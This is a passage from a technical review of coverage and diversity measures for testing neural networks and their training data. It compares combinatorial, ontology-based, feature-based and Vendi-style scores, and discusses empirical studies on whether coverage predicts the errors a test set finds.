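The 31% is a concern because the system meets conditions it was not trained on. The 27% may only mean that the team collected snow images it does not need, or made the recordings in summer. The difference between the two directions can be much larger. When Cody and colleagues compared upright digits with digits rotated by 90 degrees, 28% of the pairs in the upright set were missing from the rotated set, but only 9% of the pairs in the rotated set were missing from the upright set.

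In SMIRK, comparing the test images with the training images would reveal the missing child if pedestrian type was one of the factors. But a combination missing from both datasets does not affect the score. A team that randomly splits one collection into training and test data will therefore usually get a score near zero, even if the collection barely resembles real use.

### How often a combination appears

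Both scores count a combination as covered if it appears even once. This makes sense for ordinary software, where one test is often enough to expose a fault. But a model adjusts its weights gradually over many examples, so Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that a single occurrence may not be enough to influence it. *Frequency coverage* describes how often each combination appears in the training data.

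Suppose the team adds 991 images of cars on dry roads by day to its original nine. The 2-way coverage is still 100%. But if the team wants at least 30 examples of each pair, only three of the 21 pairs have that many: day with dry, day with car, and dry with car. Night with cyclist, for example, still has only one.

Deciding how many examples are enough is harder. In a pilot study with several classical learning methods, Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that uneven frequencies could raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not always remove the effect. Standard methods for ranking features by importance did not predict which imbalances would matter. A team can therefore use frequency coverage to find rare combinations, but not to predict whether the model will do badly on them.

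### Under-represented patterns

A list of rare combinations can be very long, and most entries may follow from a few large gaps. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a database method that reports only the large gaps. A *pattern* fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, and its coverage is the number of records that match it. The user sets a minimum coverage, and the paper mentions a rule of thumb of about 30. A pattern below the minimum is a *maximal uncovered pattern* if leaving any one of its fixed attributes open gives a pattern that reaches the minimum.

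If the road images contained no snow, for example, the pattern "snow" would fall below the minimum. The 11 more specific patterns that include it, such as snow at night or a cyclist on snow by day, would also fall below the minimum, but the method would report only "snow".

Asudeh and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a dataset about 6,889 people that journalists at ProPublica collected to investigate racial bias in predictions of reoffending. They used four attributes (sex, age, race and marital status) and a minimum of 10 records. Each attribute value on its own reached the minimum, but the dataset had 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two attributes. It contained just two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times, so a model could easily learn to wrongly predict that widowed Hispanic people in general will reoffend.

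The method can also select which records to collect. One new record can help fill several gaps, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the combination of attribute values that matches the most remaining gaps. The resulting list may not be the shortest possible, because finding the shortest would take too long for large problems. To fill the two-attribute gaps in COMPAS, the algorithm selected five kinds of people, including widowed Hispanics between 20 and 40.

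A human expert still has to choose the attributes and rule out unrealistic combinations. For COMPAS, Asudeh and colleagues ruled out anyone under 20 who was not single. But a few 19-year-olds are married, so a rule like this can hide a real gap in the data. Software tools leave similar decisions to their users. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* describes separate measures for balance, diversity, coverage and completeness, but judging whether the data are representative and relevant still depends partly on the user's knowledge of the domain.

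### Completeness against an ontology

An *ontology* is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. An ontology for road scenes might include children as a kind of pedestrian, and the relation that a parked car can hide a pedestrian. Ontology-based completeness is the share of these kinds and relations that have enough examples in the dataset.

The hierarchy of kinds lets a team find gaps at several levels. SMIRK's full collection includes pedestrians and children, but an ontology that divides children into girls and boys would show that the collection has no girls. Relations add situations that a table of separate factors can easily omit, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car. They also help rule out situations that cannot occur. An ontology has the same weakness as a set of factors, because engineers write it and anything they leave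 out never counts as a gap.

### Features learned from the data

When nobody can list the factors, a second network can look for them. *Input distribution coverage*, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, introduced, applies combinatorial coverage to features that a *variational autoencoder* has learned. This type of network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Its training also pushes each number towards a standard bell curve, so a tester can work out which combinations of values are plausible. The measurement has four steps:

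1. A filter removes test inputs that look too different from the training data.
2. The autoencoder converts each remaining input into its list of numbers. The tester ignores numbers that carry no information and removes inputs whose combination of values is too improbable.
3. The tester divides the range of each number into intervals, which play the part of factor values.
4. The score is the share of all plausible *t*-way combinations of intervals that the inputs cover.

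Dola, Dwyer and Soffa illustrate this with four test images from a dataset of simple shapes. The filter removes one image because it is entirely black. Five of the autoencoder's ten numbers carry information, and on this dataset such numbers correspond roughly to position, size, rotation and shape. Each of the five is divided into four intervals, which makes 20 to cover. The three remaining images fall into 11 of them, so the 1-way coverage is 55%. Two more images, generated by the same autoencoder, would cover the other nine. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues later developed this idea into a way of generating test inputs that are varied or deliberately rare.

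The features do not need names, so the team does not have to list factors. But an empty interval has no description of what is missing, so someone may have to generate an image from it and look.

Both the filter and the autoencoder learn from the training data, which is a bigger limitation for a safety case. *TEASMA* (2023) describes the training set as representative of the operational domain, but the safety case has to establish that. In SMIRK, if the training set has no images of children, the filter might reject such images or the autoencoder might treat the children as small adults, and neither outcome would lower the score. Input distribution coverage can therefore show that a test set misses part of the training data, but it cannot detect gaps in how the training data cover the domain.

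### Scores for variety alone

Variety scores do without any list of required situations and measure only how much the items differ from one another. *Geometric diversity* represents each image as an arrow in a space of features. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, took the features from VGG-16, a network trained on general photographs, so they did not need the model under test. If each row of a matrix *V* holds the features of one image in the set *S*, the score is a determinant:

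G(*S*) = det(*V V*ᵀ)

The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. For two arrows of length 1, it is 1 when they are at right angles, 0.25 when the angle between them is 30 degrees, and 0 when they coincide. A single duplicate flattens the box, so the whole set scores zero however varied the other images are. The score is also zero if there are more images than features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore removed duplicates and recommended taking features from a VGG-16 layer that has enough of them. They also used the logarithm of the determinant, because the determinant itself can become too large for a computer to store.

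The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed from measures of biological diversity, handles duplicates better. The user chooses a function that gives the similarity of any two items, usually between 0 and 1. The similarities of *n* items form an *n* × *n* matrix *K*, and the score uses the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ*ₙ* of *K*/*n*:

VS = exp(−Σ λ*ᵢ* log λ*ᵢ*)

The Vendi score is an "effective number" of different items. Two completely different images score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75. If a set contains two completely different images and a copy of one of them, its Vendi score is 1.89, but its geometric diversity is zero.

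The choice of similarity function can reverse a comparison. Take the three sets of ten photographs from the earlier example. Set A was complete, set B came closest to the true proportions, and set C showed ten different adults in daylight. Suppose one function counts two photographs as identical when they show the same situation, and another when they show the same person. Both give 0 otherwise:

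| Set | Situations present | Vendi score by situation | Vendi score by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Set C has the highest possible score when its items are compared by person, even though it contains no children and no dusk scenes, and the lowest possible score when they are compared by situation. Because the score uses no reference dataset, it cannot be used to detect that the dataset lacks something the domain requires. Not needing a reference is still an advantage for many purposes, and Friedman and Dieng count it as one.

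The Vendi score also gives rare items little weight. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) addresses this by adding a setting called the *order*, which changes how much common items count. Measured by situation, set B scores 2.9 at order 0.1, where its single dusk picture counts almost fully. It scores 2.2 at order 1, the original version, and 1.4 at infinite order, where only the largest group matters. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. Because the Vendi score grows with the number of items, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compares sets of exactly eight texts.

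### Training data for language models

Text is harder to divide into factors than road scenes. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes three main ways to measure the diversity of text: calculating distances between texts, grouping texts into clusters, and asking a language model to judge. The distances usually come from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

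Adding up all the distances between texts can give repetitive data a higher score than varied data. Suppose four texts form two pairs of duplicates, at positions 0, 0, 10 and 10 on a line. Summing the distances from each text to the others gives a total of 80, while four texts spread evenly from 0 to 10 get only 66.7. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, proposed a score called NovelSum that gives more weight to close neighbours. It divides the distance to a text's nearest neighbour by 1, to the second nearest by 2, and so on. With this change alone, the duplicates score 33.3 and the evenly spread texts 34.4.

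NovelSum also increases distances in crowded regions of the pool from which the team selects its data. Yang and colleagues reason that two texts about mathematics or code can be close in meaning and still teach a model different things. The full formula is

NovelSum = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* (1/rank*ᵢⱼ*)^α × σ*ⱼ*^β × *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

where *d* is the distance between two different texts, rank*ᵢⱼ* is the position of text *j* among the neighbours of text *i*, and σ*ⱼ* is large when text *j* lies in a crowded region. The settings α and β control the strength of the two adjustments.

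Yang and colleagues compared NovelSum with 11 older scores. They selected 53 sets of 10,000 examples in different ways, trained the language model LLaMA-3-8B on each, and measured the results on two chat benchmarks. NovelSum's average correlation with performance was 0.97, compared with 0.78 for the Vendi score and a slightly negative value for the share of distinct words. The 0.97 probably overstates how well NovelSum predicts performance, because they designed it after studying where the older scores failed on these sets, and changing α from 1 to 2 lowers the correlation to 0.81. With Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 sets, the correlation was still 0.90. But the benchmarks test general chat ability, so a model could do well on them even if its training data lacked a rare topic that matters for safety.

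Other recent measures count the internal features that a dataset activates in a language model. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. In Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, for example, one feature responds to questions about robbery and another to requests for help with cheating in exams. Their score, *feature activation coverage*, compares a dataset with a large reference collection of relevant texts:

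FAC = (number of task-relevant features that the dataset activates) / (number of task-relevant features that the reference collection activates)

Another language model labels which features are relevant to the task. Those that only the reference collection activates are the dataset's gaps, much as in set-difference coverage, and Li and colleagues generated new training texts to fill them. The dataset's count should include only features that the reference collection also activates. Otherwise, irrelevant extra features could offset the missing ones, and the score could reach 100% despite the gaps.

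Computing this score requires access to a language model's internals, though not necessarily those of the model the team is training. Li and colleagues found that gaps identified with a LLaMA model also helped them choose useful training texts for Mistral and Qwen models. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) also applies sparse autoencoders to images, using common features to measure representativeness and rare ones to measure diversity.

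A topic missing from the reference collection can never appear as a gap in the score. The list of features also changes with the amount of data used to train the autoencoder. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of the same design on different amounts of data from one language model and compared them with a version trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features strictly matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Two teams could therefore measure the same dataset with the same language model and get different lists of gaps.

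## Whether the reasons behind code coverage apply to neural networks

Coverage of neural networks owes its credibility to coverage of ordinary programs. Researchers have studied for decades how well coverage works there, and their findings are less favourable than its place in aviation rules might suggest.

### How well coverage predicts fault finding in programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew random subsets of the tests that the developers had written. They drew 1,000 subsets at each size, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where a program had that many, which made 31,000 test suites. For faults they used *mutants*, copies of a program with one small deliberate mistake in each. They then compared coverage with the share of mutants that each suite detected, using Kendall's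 τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For statement coverage, ignoring the size of the suites, they found:

| Program | All mutants | Only mutants in lines the suite ran |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

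The right-hand column shows whether suites with higher coverage are also more thorough in checking the code they run. For HSQLDB, a database, they were less thorough. They ran a lot of code but missed many of the mistakes in it.

The high figures on the left are due in large part to suite size, because a suite with more tests both runs more code and catches more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of equal size, the correlations fell. For Joda Time, the correlation dropped to about zero. For Apache POI, counting all mutants, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage, so Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the aviation requirement for MC/DC may add cost without improving quality. That inference is shaky, because few of their suites came near the full coverage that the aviation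 rule demands.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to holding test set size fixed. Developers write tests to exercise something in the program rather than to reach a set number, so size and coverage grow together. Fixing size therefore removes most of the variation in coverage, which by itself weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection.

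They also point out a statistical trap in studies that ask whether a suite detects one particular fault, yes or no. A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1. If a share *p* of the suites detect the fault, and the other variable follows a bell curve, the highest possible value is

*r*_max = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that a share *p* of values exceed. This is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when a tenth do. For one fault in the Closure program, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect it. A random tenth of the tests will include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time, so the ceiling is 0.56, and an observed correlation of 0.31 looks weaker than it is. This trap does not directly affect Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated coverage with a share of many mutants. The objection about fixing size does.

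For their own comparison, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults that developers had found and repaired. For each fault, they built a test suite by adding existing tests in random order, keeping a test only if it raised coverage, and repeated this 100 times. On average, these suites were more likely to detect the fault than equally large suites of random tests. But when they removed tests from suites that detected a fault while keeping the same full coverage, many of the smaller suites no longer detected it, because the removed tests had found the fault without adding to coverage.

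The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Using coverage to choose tests works better than choosing them without guidance, but the final coverage percentage is a poor measure of how good the resulting test suite is.

### Few conditions cause most software failures

Combinatorial coverage has its own evidence, which comes from records of what made programs fail. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier findings. Among medical device recalls, 109 reports were detailed enough to show how many conditions had to coincide before the device failed. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of those flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more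 than 70% of failures. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions. *Our Research Program*, a later summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the same limit for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

A device with 20 inputs of 10 values each has 10^20 possible settings, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four values. If no failure depends on a combination of more than four values, those tests are in effect exhaustive. This assumes, they say, that the program's behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events and that each input has only a few distinct values. They also admit that nobody can know in advance the largest number of values that interact to cause a failure.

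The structure of code helps to explain the pattern. Slides from NASA (2012) describe a failure that occurs when an altitude setting is 0 and a flow volume is below 2.2. The faulty code is inside an `if` statement that checks volume, which is inside another that checks altitude, so a test has to satisfy both conditions to reach it. A failure that depends on seven conditions would need roughly seven nested `if` statements, which programmers seldom write.

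### A learned error has no address

Code coverage assumes that a fault has a specific location in the code. The mistyped `and` in the braking program is on line 2, so no test that skips line 2 can reveal it, and an engineer can correct it without changing the rest of the program. Even Sun, Huang and colleagues, who design coverage criteria for neural networks, write in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that testers cannot apply the traditional measures directly.

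A toy detector shows why. It measures how upright a shape is (*u*) and how tall it is (*h*), and reports a pedestrian when 2*u* + 3*h* − 4 is above zero:

| Object | *u* | *h* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 1 | 1 | Reported, correctly |
| Child | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Missed |
| Post | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 | Ignored, correctly |

The error comes from the combination of numbers in the formula, not from any one of them. Raising the 2 enough to detect the child makes the detector report the post as well, and so does raising the 3 or lowering the 4. Changing the formula to either 5*u* + 3*h* − 6.4 or 4*u* + *h* − 4.35 gets all three objects right. A real network may have billions of weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them to suit many examples at once, so the same weights contribute to both right and wrong decisions.

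The image of the adult already uses every number in the detector's formula, so a tester who tried only images of adults would run the whole detector without learning anything about how it performs on children.

"Fault" also means something different for neural networks. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, observe that engineers expect a network to get a small share of inputs wrong, and in a sense intend it, because a model that fits its training examples too closely does worse on new ones. They add that one failing input hardly helps anyone debug a network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues preserve part of the original meaning by grouping misclassified images that seem to share a cause and counting each group as one fault. The number of groups is more informative than the number of errors, but a group is still a set of images and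 doesn't show which weights to change.

### Inputs on the same path need not behave alike

Software testers try one input per path because they expect the other inputs on that path to pass or fail with it. Li and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which either all the inputs that cover a part cause an error or none do. Ordinary code only approximates this. For example, a line that divides by a speed works for every value except zero.

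In a network, the expectation can fail however finely the tester defines a path. Among images that switch on exactly the same ReLU neurons, the values that decide the class are weighted sums of the pixels plus a constant, much like the formula of the toy detector. That detector applies the same formula to the adult and the child, and the result is right for one and wrong for the other. So even when two images share one of Huang's activation patterns, which record the state of every neuron, a correct result for one does not guarantee a correct result for the other.

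Images of the same class tend to activate similar neurons. Pei and colleagues took this as a sign that neuron coverage reflects variety. *NCCR* (2025) found the same pattern in three small digit-recognition networks, but concludes that raising coverage for its own sake makes little sense if an image's class largely determines which neurons it activates.

How far inputs behave alike is a matter of degree, and Li and colleagues use a standard formula to express it. Let *H* be 1 when the network is right about an input and 0 when it is wrong, and let *Z* be the part of the network's internal space into which the input falls:

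Var(*H*) = E[Var(*H* | *Z*)] + Var(E[*H* | *Z*])

The left side is the total variation in correctness. On the right, the first term is the variation among inputs in the same part, and the second is the variation between parts. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time, which makes the total 0.09. If all the errors fall in parts where the network is always wrong, the first term is zero. One test in each part would then give the exact accuracy, provided the tester knew how often each part occurs in use. If the network is right 90% of the time in every part, the second term is zero, and spreading the tests over the parts does not help.

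Real networks fall somewhere in between. Li and colleagues chose test images to match the distribution of activity in a network's last hidden layer, and they needed about half as many labelled images as random sampling to estimate accuracy equally precisely. Internal activity therefore does carry information about where errors lie. But they got this gain by matching the proportions found in use, which a coverage score ignores, and a similar attempt with surprise scores failed.

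### Uncovered parts, and parts that nobody checked

An engineer who finds an unexecuted line of code can read the condition for running it and write a test that meets that condition. Inozemtseva and Holmes have doubts about the coverage percentage but still recommend coverage for finding under-tested code. The closest equivalent in a network is a ReLU neuron that stays at zero for every test, because its outgoing weights have then affected no result. But the neuron has no condition that an engineer can read, so the engineer may be unable to tell what sort of image would activate it, or whether any real image could. The gap may also not show up inside the network at all, as with the child and the toy detector.

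When a test covers part of the braking program, the tester can check the intermediate values there. For example, `near` should be true when an object is two metres away. A hidden neuron usually has no correct value to compare its activation with. At a threshold of 0.5, a neuron with an activation of 0.6 counts as covered whether or not the network recognises the child. A tester can therefore compute neuron coverage on unlabelled images, and can reach 100% without checking any of the network's answers.

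### Too coarse and too fine

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) made the best-known criticism of these criteria in a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Their argument concerns where errors lie in the space that a criterion divides up. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) restate it in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, saying that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for ordinary images that a network gets wrong.

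Coverage criteria are too coarse for adversarial examples because such examples occur nearly everywhere. A region that a correctly classified image has covered probably also contains altered images that fool the network, so covering a region does very little to rule out errors there.

Ordinary errors have the reverse problem, in that a criterion can divide inputs too finely to help find them. Suppose a criterion records the joint on/off state of 20 neurons, which gives 1,048,576 possible patterns. A test set of 10,000 photographs can reach fewer than 1% of them. If the network misclassifies 100 of the photographs, those errors are scattered over a million patterns, and reaching one more pattern is unlikely to reveal another error. A finer division would do more to separate adversarial examples from their harmless neighbours, but it would also spread the ordinary errors more thinly, so no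 setting of the criterion solves both problems.

Li and colleagues also offer an explanation for the early successes. Programs such as DeepXplore altered images both to raise coverage and to make networks err. Li and colleagues think it likely that the second aim alone accounts for the errors found. Only comparing the same search with and without the coverage aim can show whether they are right.

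They describe their evidence as a preliminary exploration, and the part about natural images comes from initial experiments. The geometric argument applies more strongly to criteria with very many targets than to plain neuron coverage, which has few targets and tends to saturate. The objection about natural errors matters more for a safety case, unless someone might attack the system deliberately.

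### What the defenders can answer

One reply is that a measure can help a program generate unusual inputs even if it is useless as a pass mark for certification, much as coverage helped Chen and colleagues choose better tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) take this position on NLC, the variance-based criterion, in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They deny that NLC is a coverage criterion, because it lacks the formal properties of one, but accept that it could guide automatic test generation. They also object that NLC's designers evaluated it by assuming that the more diverse of two test sets deserves the higher score.

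Wang, Choi and colleagues, however, argue in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* that testers who want to find misclassified inputs should look first at the inputs most likely to be misclassified, rather than aim for diversity. Defending coverage as a search method then requires evidence that it finds errors a direct search would miss.

The other reply is to measure coverage on the data instead of the network. Cody and colleagues point out that set-difference coverage compares natural inputs with other natural inputs, so the many adversarial examples are not counted. They also report results on data gaps and errors that they believe refute Li and colleagues' experiments. They defend the comparison by equating the data with a network's input layer, which is a stretch because a factor such as "has a closed loop" is not a pixel value.

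Still, a team can understand and fill a gap in named factors, such as "no cyclist on snow at night", which it can't do with a gap in neuron coverage. But a detector can behave differently on images that share the same combination of factors, for example by recognising one child at dusk and missing another.

### Would a small-interaction rule hold for learned models?

The case for testing combinations of only two or three factors would be much stronger if learned models followed the pattern that Kuhn and colleagues found. Their failure records come from written programs, and they asked for studies of other kinds of software before anyone extended the result. The figures vary even among written programs. On NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of certain flaws in the planning software but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

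The explanation from nested `if` statements does not apply to neural networks. A network mixes its inputs in large sums at every layer, so its structure does not prevent an error from depending on many pixels. The rule might still hold for broad factors such as light and weather, if most of a road detector's errors came from two or three bad conditions together. Showing this would require collecting many failures of learned models and identifying the smallest set of conditions behind each, similar to the work on medical recalls.

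The rule would also need rewording to cover failures that happen only some of the time. In the altitude example, the two conditions cause the failure every time, but darkness and rain together may only raise a detector's error rate, say to 20%. A test with one image of that combination would then show no error four times out of five, and a tester would need 14 independent images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

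### What a coverage figure could prove

A coverage score proves that a set of inputs meets a stated share of a list of requirements. For training data, it proves that examples of certain combinations were present, and leaves open whether the model learned from them. To get from full *t*-way coverage without a single failed test to the claim that a system has no failures, a team would need four further facts:

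- the list of factors includes everything that can contribute to a failure;
- no failure needs more than *t* factor values at once;
- all inputs with the same combination of values succeed or fail together;
- someone compared every result with the right answer.

A program with a few discrete settings can come close to this. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that tests of all four-way to six-way combinations caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught, though NIST adds that this is not guaranteed. A detector that reads camera images does not meet the third condition.

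A low coverage score can prove more than a high one. If a correctly labelled road dataset contains no cyclist on snow at night, nobody has tested that case with it. A high score sets no upper limit on how often the system will fail, because that requires statistics on failures in use. In the earlier example, nine images covered all 21 pairs of light, surface and object. Even if those nine were a random sample from real use, a detector that fails on one image in 20 would have a 63% chance of getting all nine right.

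## Studies comparing coverage scores with the errors a test set finds

If a high coverage score indicates a good test set, test sets with higher scores should expose more errors. Researchers generally check this by taking one trained network, building hundreds of test sets for it, and correlating each set's coverage with the number of errors it exposes. Because the network stays the same, the results apply only to test sets and can't show whether a coverage score computed on training data predicts anything.

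In studies that compare coverage scores with the errors a test set finds, the size of the test sets and the definition of a fault can determine the result in advance.

### How test-set size creates a correlation

Suppose a criterion has many targets, each input has a 1% chance of hitting any given target, and the network gets one input in ten wrong whichever targets it hits. Coverage then has nothing to do with errors. Yet on average a tester would see this:

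| Inputs in the test set | Coverage | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 |
| 100 | 63% | 10 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 100 |

Across the three sizes, coverage and errors rise together perfectly. Among test sets of 100 inputs each, the correlation would be zero.

Early evaluations of neuron-level criteria were open to this mistake. The criteria's designers measured the coverage of an ordinary test set, added an equal number of adversarial examples, and took the rise in coverage as a sign that the criterion was sensitive to errors. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) also tested the effect of adding ordinary images, as a control. (This is not the Chen team that studied bugs in ordinary programs.) They took 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and measured the k-multisection coverage of the network ResNet-20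 at 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

Holding test-set size fixed removes this effect but leaves less variation to correlate, as it does with ordinary programs. For example, a network that is right 98.7% of the time makes about 13 errors per 1,000 images, and most random sets of that size will contain between 9 and 17 errors.

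### What counts as a fault

Suppose one test set for a pedestrian detector contains 50 nearly identical pictures of a child at dusk, and the detector gets all 50 wrong for the same reason. A second set produces ten errors with ten unrelated causes. The first set finds five times as many errors, but the second finds ten times as many causes. Any variety score would rank the second set higher, so it would correlate negatively with faults if each error counts as a fault, and positively if each cause does.

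Kim and colleagues, who published a critique of the NLC criterion in 2026, list several things that researchers call faults in a neural network: adversarial examples, ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong, mistakes in the training program, and badly chosen training settings. They find that work on coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples, and suggest this is largely because those were known earlier and are widely seen as a threat. Ordinary errors usually matter more than adversarial examples for a safety case.

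### Results at a fixed size

Chen, Yan and colleagues ran the most thorough of the early comparisons. They used nine pairs of networks and datasets, for tasks involving photographs, car steering and spoken words. For each pair, they generated as many adversarial inputs as there were ordinary test inputs. For each attack method, they then built 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. The computation took more than six months.

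They compared seven scores with the share of adversarial inputs in each set. The measure was Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Four of the seven scores gave these values for sets of 1,000 inputs, where each range covers the different attacks:

| Network and data | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong activation | Likelihood-based surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
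| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | −0.14 to 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.25 to 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.12 | −0.18 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.36 to −0.25 | −0.62 to −0.33 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.39 to −0.06 | −0.09 to 0.34 | −0.25 to −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.34 | −0.11 to 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
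| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 to 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.24 | −0.08 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Dave, steering | −0.86 to 0.19 | −0.43 to −0.03 | −0.65 to 0.53 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Chauffeur, steering | −0.06 to 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.16 to 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The neuron-level criteria did badly. Chen and colleagues call a correlation moderate if it is 0.4 or higher. The correlation for k-multisection coverage reached that level in one of 29 cases and was negative in 13. Strong activation coverage did best of the five neuron-level criteria they tried, reaching 0.4 or higher in five cases.

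In Chen and colleagues' tests of the steering network Dave, the relationship between strong activation coverage and the share of altered images depended on the kind of fault. Coverage rose with the share of altered images when they blocked part of the camera image (correlation 0.53) and fell when they changed the lighting (−0.65). A tester therefore could not tell from the coverage score alone whether a higher score meant more altered images or fewer.

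Surprise coverage, which compares a network's responses to test inputs with its responses to the training data, gave the favourable result. Its likelihood-based version had a moderate or stronger correlation for five of the nine pairs, and the correlation was very high for the digits and both steering networks. It failed on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the collections with the most classes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the networks' lower accuracy on those collections, because the surprise calculation relies on the class the network assigns, which is often wrong.

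The good results also depend on where the upper limit of surprise coverage is set. Chen and colleagues first set it at the highest surprise value of any test input. When they lowered it to exclude the top tenth of values, the correlation fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08 on the digits, and from around 0.7 to about −0.86 on ResNet-20. This is probably because many adversarial inputs had the highest surprise values, so the lower limit excluded the inputs that the score had been picking up. Nobody has a rule for setting the limit on a new system, and with a wrong choice, a higher score can go with fewer errors found.

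Chen and colleagues also built test sets from ordinary inputs alone and counted wrong answers, which is the comparison most relevant to a safety engineer. Of 61 cases, 45 showed no significant correlation between coverage and errors, 13 showed a weak positive one and three a negative one. The highest correlation was 0.20. Chen and colleagues explain that errors were too few to vary much between sets, which is the problem with random draws described above. That explanation is convincing for the digits, where the network gets 1.3% of inputs wrong, but less so for VGG-19 on ImageNet, which gets about 35.3% of photographs wrong. The result rules out a strong link between coverage and ordinary errors in random test sets, but it leaves open whether coverage could be used to distinguish a carefully designed test set from a careless one.

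### Counting causes instead of errors

Aghababaeyan and colleagues redefined a fault as a cluster of similar mistakes rather than a single misclassified image, so 50 misclassified pictures of the same child at dusk would count about once. They also used natural images because, they argued, adversarial ones are mostly unrealistic and test robustness rather than accuracy.

One study used four datasets and five networks to compare existing coverage criteria with three measures of variety that don't require running the network under test. The measures were geometric diversity, which is the volume that the images span in a space of features; the standard deviation of the features; and *normalized compression distance*, which relies on similar items compressing well together. The distance is normalized for length because a difference of 1,000 bits is minor between strings of a million bits but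 leaves strings of 1,200 bits with little in common.

Geometric diversity performed best. It correlated positively with the number of fault clusters, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that it far outperformed the coverage criteria in both revealing faults and computing time. The coverage criteria correlated with neither faults nor variety. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for natural inputs, and the agreement is somewhat more convincing because the two teams defined faults differently.

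Some of the correlation between geometric diversity and faults may come from the way Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults, which was by clustering errors. A set of images that spreads widely over a feature space tends to fall into more clusters if the clusters also depend on features. Grouping errors by appearance also assumes that errors that look alike share a cause, and an engineer would have to repair the network to check this.

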